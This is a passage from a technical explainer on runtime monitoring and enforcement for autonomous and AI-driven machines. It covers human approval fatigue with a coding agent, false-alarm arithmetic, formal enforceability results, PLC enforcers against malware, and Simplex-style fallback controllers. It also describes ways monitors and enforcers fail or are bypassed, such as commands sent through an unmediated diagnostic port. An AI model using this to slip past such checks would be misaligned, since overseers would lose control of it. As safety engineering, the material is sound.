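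Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed both without changing their wording, partly because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The details also remain unsettled. According to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, the European standard on logging and human oversight was still under development in December 2025.

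The two articles will not apply directly to many of the machines discussed here. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, which would probably include a robot like the one in the nuclear plant, to a part of Annex I that is exempt from most of the Act's requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation has a similar arrangement, in which the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

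Neither article specifies how many seconds an overseer should have, but a stop button is useful only if someone has time to reach it.

### Alerting a person

An alert adds to the decision time because a person has to notice it, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. In the one case measured in the Tempe records, the driving system sounded an alert about 19 minutes before the crash because it was about to disengage, and the operator took manual control 3 seconds later.

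This was a single routine event, and Uber's procedures required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. Someone in a control room could easily take longer, while a driver already watching the hazard may need less. Still, 3 seconds is longer than the 2.5 seconds the Volvo warning would have given in the simulation. Automatic braking was enough in most of the simulated cases with only 1.4 seconds left.

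NTSB cites research from factories, air traffic control and aviation showing that people are poor at watching an automated system for failures and miss more of them when the system rarely fails, an effect it calls automation complacency. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each car, which it had stopped doing about five months before, and added a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

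A system can remove the time pressure by holding an action until a person approves it. AI agents that write and run software often work this way, proposing a command and waiting for the user's answer. The weak point is then the user's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

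Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

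The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on a real project. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the testers refused very few of the commands that were meant to be obvious, and their refusal rate fell during the session, as would be expected if they were getting tired.

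Users seem to pay more attention to questions that are less frequent and more substantial. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. It would make sense to ask fewer questions and choose them carefully.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The number of alarms depends on how often the monitor checks as well as how accurate it is. Suppose it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. At 36,000 checks an hour, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour on average, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift.

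If a real violation happens once in 1,000 hours and the monitor never misses one, the operator receives 3,600 false alarms for each real one. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99.97% of the time. To reduce false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor could raise at most one in 36 million checks.

Many monitors of neural networks fall far short of this. Among the runway monitors described earlier, the one with the fewest false alarms wrongly rejected 6.6% of all pictures. At one picture a second, that would be nearly 240 false alarms an hour.

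A common remedy is to require several failed checks in a row. If errors in successive checks are independent, two in a row occur once in 100 million pairs of checks, so the false alarm rate falls from 3.6 an hour to about one every 2,800 hours. Requiring the second failure adds 0.1 seconds to the detection time, which seems worthwhile.

Errors in successive checks are rarely independent. A reflection that confuses a distance sensor in one check will usually still be there a tenth of a second later, and perhaps a full second later. The system then has to wait longer to filter out the same number of false alarms, which leaves less time to act. Uber's one-second hold was a wait of this kind. It might have been harmless if the system had recognised the danger 5 seconds before impact, but with only 1.2 seconds left, it used up almost all the remaining time.

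### Remedial action and what it costs

An automatic remedy can cut the decision time to milliseconds. In exchange, a false alarm now interferes with the machine as well as annoying an operator. For the inspection robot, the main options are these:

| Remedy | What happens | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The monitor discards one command and the robot waits for another | A brief delay, or no progress at all if the planner keeps repeating the command |
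| Limit | The monitor caps the robot's speed | A slower inspection |
| Stop | The robot brakes and waits for permission to continue | A late or abandoned mission, and perhaps a blocked corridor |
| Hand over | A simpler controller or a person takes control | Less capable driving, or a wait for the person |
| Restart | The planner shuts down and loads again | A period without a planner, and the loss of anything it held in memory |

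How much harm a remedial action can do depends heavily on the machine. A slow robot in an empty corridor can stop with little harm. Stopping in traffic can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight. Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash show 37 crashes and other incidents while test cars were driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Uber's worry about false alarms was plausible, but these figures don't show that it was justified, because the NTSB doesn't say how many of the rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking.

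To reject or limit a command, a monitor must also receive it before the motors do. A monitor that only receives a copy can't hold the command back, because the original has already reached the motors. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* therefore recommends against connecting a machine-learning classifier to the parts that move the machine without a checking "governor" in between. Choosing a fallback controller for a handover is a separate design problem.

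The best remedy may depend on the cause, which the monitor usually doesn't know. In an example of Leucker's, one program violates the protocol it shares with another because it uses an old version. Restarting it wouldn't help, but switching the other program to the old version does. Diagnosis takes time, however. If the inspection robot seems to be heading into cell 7 without clearance, the planner may have made a mistake, the position estimate may be wrong or the clearance message may have got lost. A restart would only help with some planner faults, but stopping is reasonable in all these cases, so the robot can stop first and leave the diagnosis for later.

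Engineers can also apply remedies in stages. The monitor for Rule 2 could limit the robot's speed when the stopping margin falls below a metre and apply the brakes at 20 centimetres. Most false alarms would then only slow the robot for a few seconds, and the early slowdown would leave more time for the decision to brake.

Anthropic's automatic check for its programming agent also works in stages. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve commands. This is sensible when an agent is stuck, but it passes the awkward cases to the same kind of reviewer who did badly in the experiment, though reviewers may do better when requests are rare.

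### Warning before the violation

Engineers can also gain time to respond by raising the alarm earlier. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) points out that an alert about a violation may come too late to be useful. A predictive monitor uses a model of the system to calculate what could happen over the next few seconds, and raises the alarm if that includes a violation.

The three readings for Rule 2 from the previous section show both the benefit and the risk. The margins were +1.8, +0.9 and −0.1 metres, and an ordinary monitor reports the violation at the third reading. A very simple predictive monitor could assume that the margin keeps falling at the same rate. After the second reading it would forecast a margin of exactly zero for the third, one reading ahead of the violation. But zero still satisfies the rule, so the monitor would raise no alarm. The forecast was wrong by 10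 centimetres because the robot's stopping distance had grown from 1.2 to 1.5 metres, and the model assumed that it would stay the same. (The obstacle was also approaching a little more slowly than before, which hid part of the error.)

The obvious correction is to add a safety allowance, so that the monitor raises the alarm if the forecast margin is below, say, 20 centimetres. This catches the violation but also causes some false alarms. The allowance has to grow as the monitor forecasts further ahead, because errors in the model accumulate.

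Suppose the robot is driving along a corridor on a path that passes half a metre to the side of the door to cell 7, and its measured heading may be wrong by 5 degrees. Over the next 4 metres, this error could put the robot 35 centimetres to the side of its predicted path, so the monitor can rule out an entry. Over 8 metres, the error could reach 70 centimetres, enough to put the robot in the doorway. A monitor that looks 8 metres ahead must either raise an alarm every time the robot passes or sometimes miss a real entry. Better sensors and models reduce the problem, but at any given level of accuracy, earlier warnings mean more false alarms or more misses.

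A model can also be wrong in ways that a modest allowance for error would not cover. Uber's driving system used a model to predict the path of every object it detected, and responded when a path crossed its own. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that objects classified as "other" would stay where they were, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only after consistently classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. As a result, the sensors tracked her for more than four seconds while the system predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

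After the crash, Uber made two changes to the model that did not require better sensors. The model now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for people crossing the road anywhere.

Fisman and Sudit propose a runtime consultant, which recommends what to do next instead of forecasting what the component will do. At each step it gives one or more actions that keep the best possible outcome achievable. At a junction between cells 4 and 7, with clearance only for cell 4, it would never recommend the turn towards cell 7. As with a car's navigation system, nobody has to follow the advice, and after a wrong turn the consultant gives new advice from the new position.

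Most of the computation happens before the run. For almost all the kinds of goal that Fisman and Sudit study, each recommendation then takes a fixed amount of time, however long the run has lasted. The consultant works from the goal rather than a model of the component, so errors in such a model can't affect it. The work is theoretical, with no trial on a real machine, and the advice only helps if a controller can and does follow it.

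## How enforcement differs from monitoring, and which rules can be enforced

A monitor can work from a copy of the messages that pass from the planner to the motors. An enforcer can block, alter, delay or add actions, so it must sit on the route between the planner and the motors and decide before an action takes effect. Rule 1 (the robot never enters a restricted cell without prior clearance) takes one bit of memory to monitor or to enforce, but "enter" must refer to a different event in each case. For a monitor, "enter" can mean the moment the bumper crosses the door line, because the monitor can still report the violation then. An enforcer can't undo a crossing, so for an enforcer "enter" has to mean the planner's command to drive in.

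### In the path of the commands

ROSMonitoring is a tool for robots that run on ROS (Robot Operating System), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) describes monitors that can write messages to a file for later checking, or check them live and publish a warning when one breaks a rule. In both cases the offending message still reaches its destination. A monitor can also sit between two nodes and filter their messages, blocking any that break the rule.

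An engineer sets up a filter by listing the nodes and channels in a configuration file, and the tool reroutes those channels through the monitor. According to *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026), the monitor sends each message to a separate program that holds the rule, and waits for a verdict before forwarding or dropping the message. The 2026 version also covers longer tasks that involve many messages, such as driving to a given cell. Earlier versions didn't link messages about the same goal or record which stage of the task they belonged to.

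Waiting for a verdict delays every message, including the harmless ones. If a check takes 20 milliseconds, the inspection robot, moving at half a metre a second, travels 1 centimetre before the check finishes, which hardly matters. A car at 30 metres a second travels 60 centimetres. Braking commands are delayed too, unless the engineers let them bypass the check.

The enforcer is also a new point of failure. If a monitor that reads a copy crashes, the robot keeps running unsupervised, but if an in-line filter crashes, no commands get through. Engineers have to decide in advance what happens in that case. The inspection robot's motors can simply stop when commands cease. A drone can't stop its motors in flight, so its designers would have to let commands through unchecked or give control to something else.

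Enforcement fails if the component can reach the motors without going through the enforcer. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), requires that the enforcer's input be complete and that the controlled program be unable to tamper with the enforcer. The first requirement is easy to get wrong because a program may have several ways to do the same thing, some of them obscure. If the robot has a diagnostic port that also accepts movement commands, a filter on the main channel misses commands sent through that port.

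### What halting can achieve

Schneider's main result is that an enforcer whose only remedy is to halt the program just before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which every violation becomes evident at some definite moment.

The argument starts from what the enforcer has to go on, namely the steps so far and the step about to happen. It has no access to other runs, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. That excludes a general ban on leaking secrets, because whether an output gives away a secret depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different. The enforcer has no access to the future either. It can't tolerate a violation in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop before they come. And if it rejects a run, it has to do so after finitely many steps. A rule that fits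 these limits is a safety property. In symbols, with P as the set of permitted runs:

for every run σ not in P, there is a number i such that no run beginning with the first i steps of σ is in P

Suppose the plant's rule is that every door the robot unlocks must eventually be locked again. A halting enforcer cannot enforce this rule. If it lets the planner's "unlock" command through, the robot may never lock the door, and halting the robot afterwards leaves the door unlocked for good. If it halts the robot before the door is unlocked, it also stops every robot that would have locked the door again.

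Halting enforcers combine well. Schneider shows that several of them in a row enforce all their rules together, so the plant's engineers can write and check Rule 1 and Rule 2 separately. This is less certain for enforcers that can add their own actions, because one that makes the robot back away from an obstacle could break another's rule against reversing.

### Soundness and transparency

Anything that enforces a stricter rule also enforces a weaker one. An enforcer that never lets the robot leave its dock therefore enforces Rule 1 perfectly, so a useful definition of enforcement has to exclude it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) uses two conditions. Let σ be the trace that the component attempts, E(σ) the trace that takes effect, and P the set of permitted traces.

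- **Soundness:** E(σ) is in P, for every σ.
- **Transparency:** if σ is in P, then E(σ) ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ means "has the same effect as". In many systems, for example, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once. The strictest choice is plain equality, which requires a permitted trace to come out unchanged. The enforcer that keeps the robot in its dock is sound but not transparent, and the reverse is true of one that passes every command.

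### Rule 1 under four kinds of enforcer

An earlier report, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), classifies enforcers by what they can do to a trace. An automaton here is a machine that moves between states as it reads each action. For Rule 1, it has two states, "not cleared" and "cleared". The table shows what each kind of enforcer does to the trace "request, enter, clear, enter".

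| Enforcer | What it can do | Trace that takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the component | request |
| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop single actions | request, clear, enter |
| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | request, *clear*, enter, clear, enter |
| Edit automaton | Drop and add actions | Any of the above, depending on its design |

The truncation automaton passes "request" and halts the planner at the first "enter". It blocks everything after that, including the second "enter", which would have been legitimate. The suppression automaton drops the first "enter", so the robot waits at the door. When the clearance arrives, the automaton changes state and lets the second "enter" through. The insertion automaton adds a clearance (in italics) before the first "enter". All four automata pass the compliant trace "request, clear, enter" unchanged.

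Suppression gives the better result here, as long as the planner can handle it. A planner that does not check whether its first command took effect might go on to photograph the corridor.

The definition of transparency covers only permitted traces, so it doesn't favour suppression. An enforcer may change a forbidden trace in any way, so long as the result obeys the rule. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, consider this too lax and argue that a practical suppression enforcer should remove only the actions that break the rule.

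Ligatti and colleagues show that the extra powers don't make more rules enforceable if the enforcer has to pass each action of a permitted trace before it considers the next. When the component may attempt any sequence of actions, truncation, suppression and insertion automata can each enforce all safety properties and no others in this way. To enforce any other rule, an enforcer would have to handle a trace that breaks the rule so far but might still come to satisfy it. If it passes the trace on, the component may stop there and leave the rule broken, but if it changes the trace, it can no longer deliver the original if that turns out to be permitted.

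A monitor can sometimes enforce more rules when engineers know in advance how the component behaves. If every program on a computer closes its files before it exits, even a truncation automaton can safely allow a file to stay open for a while. Engineers can seldom rule out sequences of commands from a neural network, so this is little help with the planner.

### When an enforcer may insert a clearance

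The insertion automaton in the table made the trace comply by issuing its own clearance. Such insertions are ordinary in the formal theory. In Khoury and Hallé's example, a program may write only to an open file, and an enforcer can satisfy this rule by inserting "open" before the write. In an example from *Edit Automata*, a passenger boards a San Francisco cable car without showing a ticket, and an automaton inserts the action of showing it to the driver.

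Opening a file is a technical step that any program with access may take, but a clearance records that somebody in the control room has decided the cell is safe to enter, and a ticket records that somebody has paid. If the enforcer fabricates either record, the trace satisfies the formula but the rule no longer serves its purpose.

Inserting "clear" would be legitimate if the control room had delegated the decision, for instance by allowing the enforcer to grant clearance whenever a cell is empty and its radiation reading is below a set limit. It would also be legitimate if the control room had given clearance but the message was lost, and the enforcer could confirm this in the control room's records. In any other case the enforcer can insert a "request" and wait for the answer. Engineers can also prevent forgery by having the control room sign each clearance with a secret key that the enforcer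 lacks. Ligatti and colleagues mention that an enforcer may be unable to insert an action because it lacks a key. This is a limitation in their theory, but here it is useful because it stops the enforcer from forging clearance.

Khoury and Hallé sort actions into four groups according to what the enforcer can do with them. Engineers could use the same groups to record what it is allowed to do:

| Group | Block? | Insert? | Example from the robot |
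|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | Request for clearance |
| Suppressible | yes | no | Planner's command to enter a cell |
| Insertable | no | yes | Command to brake |
| Observable | no | no | Clearance from the control room |

Moving an action to a group that gives the monitor more power over it never makes an enforceable rule unenforceable, and may make more rules enforceable. If the monitor can only observe actions, it can enforce only rules that nothing can break.

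### Holding actions back until they prove harmless

Edit automata can enforce more than safety properties if they are allowed to delay actions. Suppose a bank requires that every withdrawal in a transfer is eventually followed by a matching deposit. This is a liveness property, because a missing deposit could still come later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back the withdrawal while the program continues as if it had happened, then releasing both actions when the deposit arrives. If the program attempts withdraw, deposit, withdraw and then stops, only the first two actions take effect. Database transactions use the same idea and take effect either as a whole or not at all.

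The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if

an infinite run is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are permitted

The automaton can release all the actions it has held back whenever the run so far is permitted. This keeps happening in a permitted run, so every action is eventually released. If the run is forbidden, it eventually stops happening, and the automaton releases nothing past the last permitted point. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program that takes any action must eventually run an audit.

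Some sensible rules cannot be enforced. One example is the rule that every withdrawal must eventually be matched by a deposit. If an automaton holds actions back until no deposit is outstanding, and a new withdrawal always starts before the previous deposit arrives, the automaton holds everything back forever, even though every withdrawal does get its deposit.

For the robot, the method fails much sooner. Take the rule that the robot eventually leaves every cell it enters. The automaton would hold back "enter" until the planner sent "leave", but the planner wouldn't send "leave" until the robot was inside, so the robot would be stuck at the door. A delayed command may also be unsafe, because a turn that was safe ten seconds ago may now steer the robot into a person.

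Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge limits of this kind. An enforcer can't simulate sending an email, wait to see how the program uses the reply, and then block the email, because no reply comes unless the email is really sent. It also can't hold back an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Nearly everything a robot does falls under one of these limits. The closest physical equivalent is to check a whole plan before the robot sets off, but this can't guarantee that the robot will complete the plan, because the door may not open when it tries to leave cell 4.

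### Events that an enforcer cannot prevent

Some rules are safety properties and still can't be enforced by halting. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The enforcer can halt the program, but time keeps passing, so the wait still exceeds the limit. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

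Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), develop this into a general test. They distinguish controllable actions, which the enforcer can prevent by halting the system, from actions it can only observe, such as clock ticks. (Their "controllable" is broader than Khoury and Hallé's because the enforcer need not be able to insert the action.) A rule is enforceable only if every forbidden trace contains a point at which compliance has become impossible and the latest action is controllable. The test is exact, apart from two technical conditions: doing nothing must be allowed, and a program must be able to work out which finite traces can still be part of a permitted run.

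They illustrate it with two rules that have the same time limit:

- After a failed login, there must be no further login for three time units. The violation happens at a login, which the enforcer can block, so the rule is enforceable.
- Every request must be followed by a delivery within three time units. After three ticks the delivery may still come, so the enforcer has no grounds to step in. The violation happens at the fourth tick, which the enforcer can't block.

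The plant's rule that every alarm is acknowledged within 60 seconds is of the second kind, so the engineers can't enforce it. They can enforce a rule with a similar purpose, which says that if an alarm has gone unacknowledged for 60 seconds, the planner may not start a new movement until somebody acknowledges it. Only a movement command can violate this rule, and the enforcer can block those commands. The rule gives people a reason to acknowledge the alarm but doesn't guarantee that they will.

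Whether Rule 2 (the robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle) can be enforced depends on whether anything else can move into the robot's path. In an empty corridor, only the robot's own movement can use up the stopping distance, so an enforcer can maintain the rule. If someone steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead, the rule is broken at once without any command from the planner. To make Rule 2 enforceable around people, the engineers have to assume a limit on how suddenly someone can appear and have the robot drive slowly enough to stop in time under that assumption.

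A program can check whether a rule can be enforced before the robot is switched on, if the rule is written in temporal logic or as a finite-state machine. For rules with deadlines, Basin and colleagues show that the memory needed for this check grows exponentially with the size of the formula in the worst case. This is probably not a problem for a few short rules.

### Enforcement for industrial controllers

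A programmable logic controller is a rugged computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves in short cycles of reading sensors, computing commands and sending them. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) place an edit automaton between each controller and the plant, on its own chip. They want to contain malware that has taken over the controller, so their proofs assume very little about how the controller behaves. The approach is therefore also relevant to opaque components, because a neural network that makes mistakes is no harder to contain than a program designed to do damage.

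A program generates each enforcer from a written rule. While the controller follows the rule, the enforcer lets its commands through. When the controller breaks the rule, the enforcer drops the wrong commands until the end of the cycle and then inserts a safe sequence, so the pumps and valves are never left without instructions. Lanotte and colleagues prove that the enforcers are sound and transparent, and that the combined system can't get stuck if the rule fits the timing of the controller's cycle. In the basic design, the controller may use only half of each cycle's time, so that the enforcer has time to replace all its commands if necessary.

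The test plant was a simulated water-treatment works with three tanks, but the three controllers and three enforcers were real hardware. In one attack, malware prevented the first controller from closing the valve between tanks 1 and 2. Its enforcer had a rule that the pumps must be off when tank 1 is full. Soundness held, but the rule was too weak to prevent tank 2 from overflowing. The researchers then added a rule that the controller must close the valve in the same cycle that another controller requests it. With that rule, soundness still held, and the enforcer inserted the missing command, so tank 2 didn't overflow.

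A second attack altered the water level used by the controller of tank 2, so that controller never sent a request to close the valve. The improved rule on the first controller could not help because there was no request to act on. Preventing the overflow required another rule, on the second controller. Some other attacks tried to wear out the valve by opening and closing it rapidly, and others tried to run a pump on an empty tank. Suitable rules stopped these too.

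A deadline is enforceable if the enforcer can carry out the required action in time and has the authority to do it. For example, the enforcer could meet the deadline in "Close the valve in the same cycle" by closing the valve itself, and nobody would object to its doing so. Basin and colleagues, by contrast, consider enforcers that can only halt the system.

The chips ran far faster than the controllers, and Lanotte and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible. They leave noisy measurements to future work, and warn that a disturbance in the plant could lead an enforcer to "correct" a healthy controller. They also assume that sensor readings are genuine.

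### Enforcement between two commands

The distance between two cars changes continuously, but a cruise controller may send a command only once a second, so a rule about distance can be broken between commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an enforcer that can drop or delay the controller's commands and can also insert its own at any moment. Hybrid systems combine separate commands with continuous motion.

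The enforcer treats the controller as a black box, but it needs a model of the car. This is a hybrid automaton, a set of modes such as "accelerate" and "cruise", with equations for how speed and distance change in each mode and conditions for switching between them. In the worked example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another that is travelling at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). It starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second. Without the enforcer, the faulty controller's commands would bring it closer than 10 metres. With the enforcer, the interventions are:

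| Time (seconds) | Distance (metres) | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | accelerate | Holds the command back |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | none | Releases "accelerate" |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | none | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | accelerate | Drops the command |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | none | Inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds the car is 55.6 metres behind and only slightly faster than the car in front. Three of the five interventions happen between the controller's commands. The delay of 0.29 seconds also differs from the holding back that fails for robots, because the enforcer waits only until the distance reaches a value at which the model allows acceleration, not until the outcome of the run is known.

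The first intervention comes at nearly 99 metres, although the rule concerns 10. This enforcer is transparent with respect to its automaton, which allows acceleration only above 100 metres, and not with respect to the rule as a driver would state it. Some caution is unavoidable, because a car that is 11 metres behind and much faster than the one in front hasn't broken the rule yet, but no command can save it. Sarwar and colleagues therefore count a rule as enforceable only if every state that satisfies it offers some action leading to another state that satisfies it. They set the boundaries between modes with the help of a highest safe speed,

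v_safe = √(v_front² + 2K(d − 10))

where d is the distance in metres and K is the strongest braking, 6 metres per second squared. At 20 metres this gives 17.7 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. At 10 metres it gives the speed of the car in front.

Rule 2, "The robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle", is cautious in the same way. It permits only states in which braking still prevents a collision. A monitor could not enforce "The robot never hits an obstacle" if the robot were already moving at full speed 10 centimetres from a wall.

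The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to each command, which is fast enough for a controller that acts once a second, but an average doesn't show the slowest response. The evidence comes from a single simulated scenario in which the car in front never brakes. Sarwar and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware and handling noisy sensors to future work. The necessary calculations are possible only for certain classes of hybrid automaton.

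### Rules that can be monitored but not enforced

For each rule, the engineers at the plant can ask what event would complete a violation and whether the enforcer could prevent it.

| Rule | What completes a violation | Can an enforcer prevent it? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry without clearance | A command from the planner | Yes | Block the command |
| Able to stop before a fixed obstacle | The robot's own movement | Yes, if the model of the brakes is right | Limit the speed, then brake |
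| Able to stop before a person who steps out | The person's movement | No | Brake at once, and drive slowly near doorways |
| Alarm acknowledged within 60 seconds | The passage of time | No | Alert a second operator and block new movements |
| Back at the dock within two hours | The passage of time | Only if the enforcer can drive the robot home and the way is clear | Start the return early and alert the operator if the robot is delayed |
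| Back at the dock eventually | Nothing that a finite trace can show | No, and a monitor can't detect it either | Set a deadline |

An alert is most useful for the rules in the middle of the table, where a person must take the missing action or the action depends on a person.

The perception monitors described earlier don't fit into this table because they have no formula for a correct answer. An engineer could still put one in line to reject pictures, but the runway monitors all rejected some right answers and let most of the wrong ones through. An enforcer built on one would therefore be neither transparent nor sound for the rule that matters, that the aircraft acts only on correct answers. It may still be worth having if the aircraft can respond to a rejection with little disruption, such as by taking another picture.

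Enforcement also makes logging more important. If an enforcer drops the planner's command to enter cell 7, the resulting trace looks compliant, and an engineer who reads only that trace won't learn that the planner sent the command. A planner that sends this command forty times a day needs repair, even if the enforcer blocks it every time. The log should therefore record both what the planner sent and what the enforcer let through.

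## Taking control from an untrusted controller or correcting its commands

An enforcer can simply block an unsafe command when a robot is waiting at a door, because the robot stays where it is. But a moving robot or an aeroplane in flight keeps moving without new commands, so the enforcer has to replace the command it rejects. It can hand the machine over to a simpler controller, or correct the command just enough to make it safe. Both methods have to act while a safe option remains.

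### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for a handover is the Simplex architecture. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a simpler, verified fallback that performs less well or only brings the machine to safety. Verified decision logic chooses which of the two controls the machine. For the inspection robot, the advanced controller is the neural planner, and the fallback can be a few lines of code that apply the brakes.

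In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

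The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a machine may have broken no rule yet and still be unable to avoid breaking one, like the car under cruise control in the previous section. The decision logic therefore has to keep the machine in a smaller set of states than the rules allow, from which the fallback can still succeed.

To state this formally, let x be the machine's state at a check, such as its position and speed. Let u be the planner's command and b(x) the fallback's command. F(x, u) is the state at the next check if the machine carries out u. A is the set of states that break no rule, and S is a part of A that the machine never leaves under the fallback:

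if x is in S, then F(x, b(x)) is in S

The decision logic then applies one test:

send u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise send b(x)

A machine that starts in S stays there whatever the planner does. If the logic sends u, the test has shown that the next state is in S, and if it sends b(x), the fallback's property guarantees the same. The proof doesn't depend on the planner, so engineers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof. The proof holds only if F describes the machine correctly and x is its true state.

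For a simple machine, engineers can work out S in advance as a formula. For a complicated one this is often too hard, so the decision logic simulates the fallback from F(x, u) and checks that the fallback reaches a small set of states that engineers know to be safe, such as being parked. The simulation takes computing time while the machine is running, and its errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts.

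### The stopping calculation for Rule 2

Suppose the plant buys a faster robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. Its decision logic checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and its brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after a command. In the worst case, the robot travels 0.6 metres in the 0.3 seconds before it begins to slow. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 metres. To obey Rule 2 (the robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle), the decision logic must make the switch while at least 1.6 metres remain.

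The checking interval matters because the robot can cross the 1.6-metre line just after a check. By the next check, it is 1.4 metres from the obstacle. The brakes take hold at 1.0 metres and the robot stops right at the obstacle, so a real design would add a margin.

For speed v, checking interval T, actuation delay D and braking strength B, the condition on the distance d is

d ≥ v(T + D) + v² / 2B

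| Speed (m/s) | Travel before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

The formula assumes that the robot doesn't speed up before the brakes take hold. This is true at top speed, but at 1 metre per second the planner might be accelerating the robot. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for the whole 0.3 seconds, the robot covers 0.39 metres, reaches 1.6 metres per second and needs another 0.64 metres to stop. The total is 1.03 metres, nearly twice the figure in the table. The formal test therefore checks the state that the planner's command would lead to as well as the current one.

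The braking figure matters just as much. If a wet floor halves the braking strength, a robot that switches at 1.6 metres can hit the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second.

The engineers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. As the robot slows, its stopping distance shrinks, so the condition soon holds again. If the planner regains control at once, it may speed up and trigger the brakes again a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this "chatter" can wear out machinery. A latched design avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, for example that the robot has stopped and an operator has released it.

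### Black-Box Simplex

For the robot, a verified fallback is easy to write. For machines with complicated dynamics, no general method produces one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof of the fallback with a check during the run. At each step:

1. The planner proposes one command.
2. The fallback, which can itself be a neural network, adds a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to lasting safety.
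3. The decision logic simulates the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence is safe, the logic stores it and sends its first command. Otherwise it sends the next command from the last sequence that passed.

For the inspection robot, a sequence might be "drive on for 0.1 seconds, brake until stationary, then stay there". If the machine starts with a safe plan and the simulation is accurate, it always has a complete plan that has passed the check, so a bad proposal from either controller can do no harm. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a form of transparency, meaning that the planner keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe sequence available, the fallback always finds one, and the decision logic always accepts it.

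The logic also has to finish its simulation before the next command is due. If it runs out of time, it continues with the stored plan, so a slow computer makes the machine more cautious instead of less safe.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighter jets that started evenly spaced around a circle and each flew towards the opposite side. The advanced controller sent every aircraft straight through the centre. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had involved only two aircraft. The decision logic required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres).

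| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

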